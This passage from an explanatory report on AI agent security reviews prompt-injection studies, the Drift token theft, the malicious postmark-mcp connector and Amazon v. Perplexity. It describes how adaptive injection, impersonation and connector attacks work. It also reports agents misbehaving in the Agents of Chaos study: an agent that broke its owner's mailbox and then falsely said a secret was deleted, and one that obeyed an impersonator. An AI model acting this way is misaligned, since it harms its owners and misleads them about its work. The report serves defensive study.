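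An attacker that adapts to its target succeeds far more often. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested an automated attacker of this kind on seven models. The most resistant, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed planted instructions in 13 of 100 simulated tasks within 150 attempts per task, and in 34 within the limit of 320. The three open-weight models, including the highly capable Kimi K3, each resisted in only one task. Google's researchers had turned off the defences that normally surround its models, and the planted instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than a request to steal passwords. The 34% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that a third of thefts would succeed, but it does show that a model that almost never fails against old attacks can still be vulnerable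 to new ones.

Newer models are not always safer. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average, with rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), agents running on GPT-6 family models controlled robot arms. Instructions planted in emails, vendor updates and similar material succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases, and no model requested confirmation before it moved the arm. Those percentages suggest only about 11 cases per setting, so the exact figures mean little.

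Published rates for 2026 range from 0.1% to 99%. Much of this variation comes from the tests, which differ in whether the attacker can adapt, how many attempts count as one trial, and what the planted text is meant to make the agent do. A deployer who sees a low rate in a vendor's brochure needs to know all three details before relying on it.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

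If a model resists ten times as well, so that only 0.1% of attempts succeed, the chance falls to about 10%. But the attacker can get back to 63% by making 1,000 attempts, and sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing. This is why Willison is unimpressed by products that claim to stop 95% of attacks. If 5% get through, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. *AgentCanary* (2026) likewise attributes the main danger of planted instructions to persistence and scale, since even at moderate success rates, successful attacks accumulate as agents handle more material.

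Real attempts are not independent, though. At 0.4% per attempt, the formula predicts a 5.8% chance that at least one of 15 attempts on Opus 5 would succeed, but the measured rate was 4.8%. A model that has resisted one attack in a given situation is somewhat more likely to resist the next. But attackers don't seem to run out of ideas quickly. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and did not level off.

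The same correlation helps an attacker who has many targets. An email that works on one person's assistant will probably work on other people's copies of it, and Anthropic warns that one email to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. An attacker can also buy the same product, practise on it in private and send only the version that works. The victim's company would see that one attempt but not the several hundred before it, so a limit on suspicious messages would not help much.

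Several layers of defence make an attack less likely to succeed. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, checks incoming material for planted instructions and separately checks outgoing tool calls for dangerous actions. If each layer missed 5% of attacks independently, only 0.25% would get past both. The layers are unlikely to be fully independent, and EchoLeak got past three defences of different kinds. But unlike a filter on incoming text, a check on outgoing actions can block a transfer to an unknown address whatever wording led to it. Kurakin et al. and Dziemian et al. both conclude that training the model is not enough by itself.

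### Agents with a whole computer

Copilot could reach only Microsoft's services. OpenClaw, a free personal agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, runs on the user's computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Depending on how the user sets it up, it can open files, run commands, browse the web and use accounts that are already logged in. It also keeps notes between sessions, so an instruction that gets into its notes can affect what it does days later. An agent like this normally meets all three of Willison's conditions, and few users are likely to have a security team that would notice an attack.

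*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examined what could go wrong with OpenClaw agents that ran on isolated virtual machines and had email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The paper describes eleven cases in detail.

In one case, an agent had access to an email that contained personal details, including a social security number. It refused to give the number to someone who was not its owner, but when the same person asked for the whole email, the agent forwarded it unredacted, apparently because it did not treat the email itself as secret.

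In another case, a researcher changed his Discord display name to that of the agent's owner. The agent detected the impersonation in a channel where it could compare account details. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, it accepted him as the owner and followed his instructions to delete its own files and hand over administrator access. The attack required no hidden text. The agent relied on a name anyone could type instead of checking the reliable account number available in the system.

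Another agent tried to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner. It had no tool for deleting a single email, so it disabled its local email program, which left its owner unable to use the mailbox. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the provider's server.

The study can't show how often such failures happen, because its participants were looking for them and the paper reports the most instructive ones. It is useful for showing how varied the failures were in only two weeks with a handful of agents. Most of them would have done less damage if the agent had used a separate computer and its own accounts, containing only what it needed. Owners who do this lose much of the convenience, since the appeal of a personal agent is that it can already access everything.

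### The Binance theft

No criminal is known to have used EchoLeak, but hackers did use a victim's own AI tool in a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They stole about $6.3 billion in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

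The security executive Ori Segal thinks the attackers' use of AI has received too much attention. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), he argues that the only new element was the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to the victim, Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI.

Segal's reading is persuasive. Fake job interviews are an old way to get malicious software or a false colleague into a company. An intruder can now also take over an internal tool that already has access to valuable systems. Such a tool is a confused deputy that puts far more at risk than a mailbox, and its actions may look normal to the people who monitor those systems.

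An intruder can also hijack a tool without prompt injection, by taking over an employee's account and giving the tool instructions as that employee. Even a model that resisted every planted instruction would follow these. Limits on what the tool can do, such as requiring two people to approve any large transfer on separate devices, would help against both kinds of attack. It would be wrong to attribute the whole $6.3 billion to the AI tool, since a well-prepared group might have found another way in.

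### What data protection law requires

If criminals had used EchoLeak, the companies involved would have owed duties to the people whose details leaked. The most influential rules are in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Britain has a similar version. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but California and other states have comparable laws. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, so it would not normally apply to a leaked product design.

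Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. An employer that gives its staff Copilot is normally the controller, and Microsoft is mostly its processor. If a vendor starts to use customers' emails for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use. The agent cannot be a controller or a processor, because it is not a legal person. If it makes an unexpected choice about which files to open, the organisation using it will probably be responsible.

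It is harder to say who the controller is in Dana's case. The travel-assistant company decides how its agent searches mailboxes, so it is probably a controller. The GDPR exempts people who use data for purely personal or household reasons, but Dana is travelling to meet a client, so she or her employer may be a controller as well. The client, whose emails the agent reads, has not agreed to this and may not know that the agent exists.

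Purpose limitation requires a controller to collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. If the purpose is to rebook a client's trip, reading the client's email to find the time of the meeting would fit, but using the same mailbox to build a profile of the client's travel habits would not. The rule is awkward to apply to general-purpose agents because the deployer has to state the purposes in advance, while the agent decides during the task what to look at.

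Data minimisation requires a controller to use only the personal data needed for its purpose. In practice it resembles least privilege, but besides passwords and permissions it also covers the passages the scaffold adds to the model's text, the notes an agent keeps between sessions and the logs of its work. An assistant that searches everything an employee can open is difficult to reconcile with this principle unless the employer has first cleaned up old sharing permissions.

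The GDPR also requires security appropriate to the risk, given the state of the art and the cost. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the precautions were inadequate, but that the controller has to show they were appropriate. Since EchoLeak, a deployer can hardly say that prompt injection was unforeseeable. A deployer would have trouble defending a design that gave an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, with no approval step or check on outgoing actions.

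A controller that learns of a breach must generally tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and a processor must tell the controller without undue delay. But a breach like this one can go unnoticed. Aim's email included wording meant to stop Copilot from mentioning the message, so the employee would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image. To find such a leak, a deployer needs a record of what the agent read and sent. That record will contain a lot of personal data, so the deployer also has to limit what goes into it, who can read it and how long it is kept.

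## Drift: one vendor's agent exposes hundreds of customers

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and pick out likely buyers. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, bought it in 2024. Drift works best with access to a company's customer records, which are often held in Salesforce, so the companies using it gave it that access. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens that gave Drift this access and used them to copy data from the companies' Salesforce accounts. Unlike EchoLeak, which depended on an agent following a stranger's instructions, this attack didn't require sending the agent any messages.

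### How the theft worked

Drift used OAuth, a standard that lets one service use an account on another without knowing the password. An administrator at the customer logs in to Salesforce once and approves Drift. Salesforce then issues an access token, which usually expires fairly soon, and a refresh token, which Drift can exchange for new access tokens without anyone at the customer logging in again. This lets Drift keep working overnight, but it also lets anyone who steals the refresh token keep using the customer's Salesforce account.

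The intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, from March to June 2025, according to a company notice that The Record reported. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the Salesloft and Drift applications. The intruder then entered Drift's space on Amazon's cloud and found the customers' tokens there.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers went through many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. They counted the records and then exported large amounts of data. Their queries covered customer accounts, sales opportunities, support cases, and users' names, email addresses and phone numbers. Afterwards they searched the stolen data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data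 service Snowflake.

Google's researchers think these credentials were the main target. Support cases are a sensible place to look for them because people asking for technical help sometimes paste in a file that contains a password. A company whose support cases were stolen therefore had to replace every credential it could find in them.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft initially indicated, incorrectly, that the theft had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.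 Any company that relied on Salesloft's earlier statement may have left its other connections open in the meantime.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News (2025) later reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. The true number is probably much closer to 700 than to 22, since many companies have no duty to announce a theft of sales records, but nobody has published a confirmed total.

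SQ Magazine names Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, both of which sell security products, among the victims. It also lists Google, which contradicts Google's statement that it had never been a Drift customer. The mail accounts the attackers read belonged to Google's customers.

Salesforce restored its connection to Salesloft's other products on 7 September, as SecurityWeek reported, while Drift itself stayed offline.

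### One store of tokens

The attackers presented valid tokens, and Salesforce accepted them, just as Railway's servers had accepted the PocketOS token. They didn't guess an employee's password or exploit a flaw in Salesforce. Each customer had given the same vendor standing access, and the vendor kept all the tokens where a single intruder could take them, so customers were exposed however good their own security was.

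The agent didn't misbehave either. Google's report describes no planted instruction and no wrong decision by Drift's model. The attackers used ordinary scripts, one of which connected to Salesforce under the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". A model that resisted every prompt injection wouldn't have prevented the theft, which would have worked equally well if Drift had been a simple booking form with the same tokens.

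This was an ordinary vendor breach in most respects, although CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* included "third-party AI agent" in its headline. The breach matters for agents because they need so many access grants like these. The company behind Dana's travel assistant has access to all its users' accounts, not only hers.

The stolen tokens came from Drift's own cloud environment, so Salesloft's statement that the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift is true only in a narrow sense. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account, how the intruder reached the tokens from there, or why Salesloft stored the tokens in that environment. Without those answers, other vendors can't tell which precaution would have stopped the theft.

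Customers could still have limited what they lost. A sales chat agent probably doesn't need to read every support case, and a token without that permission couldn't have been used to read them all. Larsen and colleagues also recommend limiting how long a Salesforce session can last. But customers can narrow the permissions only if the product still works with less access, and many products ask for broad access during installation.

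### A connector that changed after an update

Drift's customers at least knew which company they were trusting. People who install connectors for their agents often rely on a stranger's code.

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as receipts and password resets from their software. Postmark had published the code for an MCP connector on GitHub. In September 2025, a developer copied that code and uploaded it under the name postmark-mcp to npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had never published its connector on npm and had nothing to do with the copy.

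Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, says the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address on the developer's server. OSV's *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, confirms that this version introduced the malicious code.

The extra line worked because the connector runs after the model has produced its tool call. The connector adds the hidden recipient, sends the email to Postmark's servers and correctly reports that the email has gone out. It never passes the extra address to the model. Koi writes that an assistant would follow a tool's request to copy everything to a random address, but in this case the model received no such request. Neither a person approving every draft nor a program checking the model's tool calls would have caught the copy,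 because both checks happen before the connector adds the recipient. The copy would show up only later, for example in a log of sent mail.

Koi's estimates of the damage are guesses. It starts from 1,500 downloads a week, assumes that 20% are in active use, and counts each of those as an organisation that sends 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports only 1,643 downloads in total, and one person can download a package many times. It also says that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September. OSV listed it as malicious on 26 September, so it had apparently been public for less than two weeks, although Koi writes of emails leaking "for months". Koi sells a product that screens packages like this one, which may explain some of the alarm.

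The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him. This prevented new installations, but existing copies kept forwarding email until their users removed them.

In June 2026, a package called mcp-server-postgres imitated the official MCP connector for the Postgres database. The official package's name begins with a prefix that only its publisher can use on npm. The imitation dropped the prefix, leaving a name that anyone can register. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026) records that the package ran its code as soon as someone installed it and sent out details of the machine, including its network name.

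Those details are worth much less than a company's email, and code of this sort sometimes turns out to be a researcher's test. But the same mechanism could have copied every password file on the machine. It also worked without an agent ever using the connector, so uninstalling the connector after a few minutes would have been too late. Coding agents can install packages themselves, so a model that gets the name slightly wrong could install the imitation without anyone choosing it.

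### What the usual remedies can do

Companies usually start with a vendor review, questioning a supplier about its security before they buy. As far as anyone has said, Salesloft didn't yet know about the intruder in its GitHub account in spring 2025, so a review then would probably have missed it. Reviewers also tend to ask about certificates and policies, but it would be more useful to ask where the vendor keeps its customers' tokens, what each token allows, and how quickly the vendor can revoke them all.

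Connectors often get no review. Koi says they are missing from companies' inventories and skip the usual vendor checks because developers install them on their own. Even a careful reviewer would have approved version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp. A company can stay on the version it has reviewed and block automatic updates. That would have kept out version 1.0.16, but it delays security fixes, and someone has to read each new version before the company adopts it.

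#### Short-lived tokens

A stolen token is less useful if it expires within an hour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, that developers often give agents long-lived keys because this is the fastest way to get the agents working. Many of these keys are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

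Shorter access token lifetimes alone would not have done much against the Drift theft. The attackers also took refresh tokens, so they could replace an access token whenever it expired. An hour is also long enough to export many records. Refresh tokens that expired after a day would have helped more, but an administrator at every customer would have had to approve Drift again every day.

A stronger version ties the token to a secret cryptographic key, so the service accepts the token only from software that can prove it holds the key. NIST recommends one such method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. A thief with only the tokens could not have used them from another computer. But if Drift had stored its keys next to its tokens, the intruder would probably have taken both.

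#### Separate identities for agents

When an agent logs in with its user's password, records of its actions look the same as records of the user's. NIST therefore wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that runs it. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, goes further by proposing a short-lived identity for each agent that includes a signature of its current code and model. Other systems would check this identity at every critical operation.

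Drift connected to Salesforce under its own identity, so Google could tell customers to search their logs for the Drift user, and Salesforce could cut off Drift without locking out any employees. Both jobs would have been far slower if Drift had used employees' passwords. But the separate identity did not prevent the theft, because anyone who steals an agent's credentials also takes on its identity. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, similarly describes compromised agents whose actions look legitimate in the logs.

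An identity check would not have caught the problem with postmark-mcp, because the right agent was sending the right email through a malicious tool. The coalition's scheme could detect the change if the signature also covered the connectors' code, but it would then raise the same alarm at every legitimate update.

Identifying agents can also reduce privacy. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring challenge at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, and asks what identification means for the people an agent acts for. If Dana's assistant showed every hotel and airline the same permanent identifier, those companies could combine their records of her searches.

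#### Signatures and lists of components

A digital signature on a connector proves who published it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher is honest. According to Koi, the developer of postmark-mcp used his real name and had a long record of legitimate projects, so he could have signed version 1.0.16 like any other.

Signatures work better against imitation. Agent software that accepted a Postmark connector only with Postmark's signature would have rejected the copy from the start. But someone would have to keep a list of each service's genuine publisher, and many connectors have no official version because volunteers wrote them.

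A software bill of materials lists the components inside a product. When Koi published its warning, a company with an up-to-date list could have checked within minutes whether it used postmark-mcp. Before the warning, the list would have shown only a package with an ordinary name. It would not have helped with Drift, because it covers code and not the outside companies that hold a customer's tokens. Companies need a separate record of every vendor with access, what the access covers and who can revoke it. That record probably would have saved the victims more time in August 2025 than any other measure listed here.

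Nvidia and 36 partners are trying to combine several of these measures. THE Journal's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Alliance for AI Agent Security* (2026) describes their alliance, which brings together open technologies for software identity, agent controls, vulnerability scanning and supply-chain security.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST's guidance has influence well beyond the US government because many companies adopt it voluntarily. Its most relevant finished document covers tokens in general, and sets out how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke them, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). NIST (2026) announced the final version on 15 September, nine months after the draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025). When the draft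 came out, KPMG noted that separate guidance for AI agents would follow.

Work on agents is at an earlier stage. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026) and asked the public to comment on agent security and identity. In its reply, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, said that current practice with agents often violates basic security principles.

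*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards such as OAuth could work for agents inside companies. The paper is mostly a list of questions, including how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how an agent can prove it has authority for a particular action.

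The proposed project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first, and concentrates on settings where a company can see and control its agents. Drift fits neither description well, because its customers trusted it but it ran on a vendor's computers, where they could not see how their tokens were stored.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, the notice for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk by one of the paper's authors, still described the demonstration as planned. NIST has also been publishing a series of blog posts on the subject. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in October.

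Another project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, adapts the institute's catalogue of security controls to AI. It got this name in October, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Its separate sets of controls for single agents and groups of agents are still proposals, and the only outline NIST has released covers predictive AI.

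The US government has the same problem with its own AI agents. In August, intelligence official Doug Cossa said that it had no unified system across agencies for establishing their identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

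## Amazon v. Perplexity: may an agent enter a site that bars it?

Salesforce had allowed Drift into its customers' accounts, but in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the site barred an agent that its customers wanted to use in theirs. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon inside the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out, and Perplexity carried on. On 4 August 2026, a federal appeals court found that Perplexity had probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against computer hacking. The decision depends heavily on which computer contacts Amazon's, so a company whose agent works differently might lose.

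### The dispute

Judge Milan Smith writes in the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), that Amazon had refused permission before Comet came out in 2025. Much of the later argument concerned the user-agent string, a short line of text that identifies a browser to each website it visits. Comet's string did not show when the assistant was in use. If it had, Amazon could have blocked the assistant and still let the customer shop by hand. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity to stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and said its Conditions of Use required agents to identify themselves.

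By then Amazon had tried a technical block. The complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon set up the block on 19 August and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string to get past the block.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, although she had earlier indicated it was a close call. According to Mondaq, she told Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The order never took effect because Chesney delayed it for a week and the appeals court then put it on hold for the length of the appeal,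 as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

### Who accessed the computer?

To win under the part of the CFAA it relied on, Amazon had to show five things about Perplexity:

1. It intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It did so without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The information came from a "protected computer", a term broad enough to cover practically any machine on the internet.
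5. The conduct caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Chesney's short order dealt mainly with authorisation. She found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She also accepted that Amazon had lost far more than $5,000, including staff time spent detecting and blocking Comet.

On appeal, the Ninth Circuit decided the case on the first element. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not need Amazon's permission under the CFAA. The court did not rule on the other four elements, and therefore did not hold that a customer's permission overrides a site's refusal.

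The judges relied on the route that the data takes:

1. The user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for the next step, such as which button to click.
5. The browser on the user's computer carries out that step and contacts Amazon again.

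This is the same loop that Dana's travel assistant ran, except that the decisions come from Perplexity's servers and only the user's computer contacts Amazon. The court took its clearest description of this arrangement from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

Smith then considered who had accessed Amazon's computers. He ruled out the assistant because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word covers people and companies but not software. However advanced the assistant is, he wrote, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In his view, Perplexity had not used that tool to gain access either. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system, and Smith reasoned that the user enters, with the assistant's help. Perplexity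 does not enter merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

The opinion gives rather little reason for treating the user, rather than Perplexity, as the one who accesses Amazon's site. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers direct the assistant, so the assistant's autonomous actions should count as Perplexity's. The same facts would support saying that Perplexity steers the customer's browser through Amazon's store. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter, and he remarked that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia.

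The rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, is probably the deciding factor. The rule applies here because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and its words mean the same thing in a civil case. Smith also worried that under Amazon's reading, a customer who used Comet could be guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime. He thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that.

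### Power Ventures

Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the same appeals court. Power ran a site that showed a user's contacts from several social networks on one page. For a promotion, it had messages sent to users' Facebook friends. Power continued after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter, and the court held Power liable under the CFAA. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the case as establishing that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their login details. The parallel with Perplexity is close, because it had also continued after a letter.

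Smith answers that the judges in 2016 simply assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's computers and focused their analysis on authorisation. This is a little awkward, since he concedes that their description implied access. He says that the two cases differ "in several respects" but sets out only this one. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* distinguishes them more concretely, on the ground that Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. That is a better reason, and it fits the court's emphasis on the data path.

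Perplexity had a favourable precedent of its own, though only from a lower court. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a browser extension copied data that Facebook had already sent to the user, and the judge held that this was not access to Facebook's computers. But that extension only recorded what the user was looking at, whereas Comet's assistant moves through the store by itself, and Smith accepts that it appears to do more than collect data passively.

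Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the judges had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, presumably *Power Ventures*, and had not deferred to Chesney's findings of fact (MLex, 2026). The court denied the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### Two other kinds of agent

The court limited its ruling to the assistant's use of Amazon on the evidence before it. It also decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, so even this dispute could end differently after a trial. Only part of the court's reasoning would apply to agents that work in other ways.

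| Part of the reasoning | The agent runs in the vendor's cloud | The agent runs on the user's computer and pursues a standing goal |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's computer contacts the site | No longer true | Still true |
| The user directs specific acts | Still true | Doubtful, because the user may never have chosen the site |
| The agent is a tool and not a person | Holds, but the vendor may be the one using it | Holds |
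| Ambiguity favours the defendant | Weaker, because there is less ambiguity about who entered | Holds |
| Liability for the vendor could make users accomplices | Holds | Holds, though a user who knew nothing of the visit is at less risk |

Suppose Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers and Dana gave it her Amazon password. Every request to Amazon would then come from Perplexity, and Tung's key analogy would fit well. Perplexity would probably have accessed Amazon's computers, and *Power Ventures* would be a serious problem for it because Amazon had refused permission in writing. The law firms Cooley and Ropes & Gray see more risk in such a design. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit.

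This is an odd place to draw the line. A cloud agent and Comet can enter the same Amazon account and buy the same things. Comet may even be harder for Amazon to detect, since its requests come from the customer's usual internet address. Perplexity receives screenshots of the customer's account in both cases, so the line does little to protect privacy. The best argument for it is that people need to know in advance what a criminal law forbids, and it is fairly easy to check which computer made a connection.

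Now suppose Comet still runs on Dana's laptop, but she has told it to keep her printer supplied with ink. Three weeks later, it orders a cartridge from Amazon while she is asleep. The data takes the same route as before, but the opinion describes an assistant that relies on direction from its user, and Dana chose neither the store nor the time. Perplexity could argue that she set a tool running, as she might set a timer. Amazon could argue that instructions from Perplexity's servers determined the store, and the court expressly left open whether Perplexity might control an assistant so closely that Perplexity itself gains entry. Perplexity would still have the stronger argument, mainly because of lenity, but with much less certainty. The word "intentionally" is also harder to apply when no person directed the act, a problem that matters more in the intrusion at Hugging Face.

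A vendor's efforts to defeat a block could matter too. In comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, which he calls murky, the brokers ran the software, but RMG passed their requests through internet addresses associated with RMG, which made the requests harder to block. Ticketmaster won. Goldman thinks the new ruling gives courts reason to look closely at what a vendor does for its users and, past some "undefined and currently invisible line", to treat the vendor as the one acting. If Perplexity did rewrite Comet within a day to get around Amazon's barrier, a court might be more likely to treat Perplexity that way.

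### Must an agent identify itself?

The judges ruled only on access, so they did not have to decide what difference Comet's missing label made. The ruling neither requires agents to identify themselves nor approves of hiding them.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which do the same with airlines. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said such services should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). In its request for a rehearing, Amazon also argued that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences".

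Amazon's security concern has some merit. Outside sellers can write product listings on Amazon, so an agent that shops there reads text from strangers while logged in to an account with a saved card. A store that knew an agent was present could ask the customer to confirm the order, or at least investigate a complaint properly. But Amazon gave the court weak evidence. Perplexity said that Amazon's expert had been unable to fully reproduce the security risks and that Perplexity had since dealt with any such risks. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Amazon also argued that the assistant might damage customers' goodwill by missing the best price or delivery option, but the judges considered this harm too abstract. These findings are about one set of documents and do not show that shopping agents are safe.

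Perplexity's main argument is that people have the right to choose their own assistants. It has also said that login details stay on the user's computer (Sriram and Nair, 2025, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*). In court it compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at the checkout. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business. That accusation is plausible, because an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable item would mostly bypass sponsored listings. Amazon also has its own shopping tools, Rufus and Buy For Me, which give it another reason to keep competitors out.

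EFF welcomed the ruling because it believes large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers who make useful tools. In a brief described in the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would discourage journalism and research in the public interest, which both use automated tools to collect information from sites that might prefer to keep them out. News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for publishers, supported Amazon.

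The two sides' positions are hard to reconcile because the label that helps a store manage risk also lets it shut out a competitor. An honestly labeled agent may be blocked the same day, so a vendor that wants to keep its customers has a reason to make its agent look like Chrome. A duty to identify agents would probably be worthwhile if the law also limited blocking them for purely commercial reasons. A legislature could write such a rule more easily than a court applying a hacking law from the 1980s. The label would need to reveal only that an agent was in use, not whose it was. User-agent strings are easy to fake, so a reliable system would need verifiable credentials like those NIST is studying.

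### Contract, tort and a second attempt

In a footnote, Smith wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. He also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the branch of law that covers harm outside a contract. Both are real risks for Perplexity. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn. hiQ won the main CFAA argument in the Ninth Circuit, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

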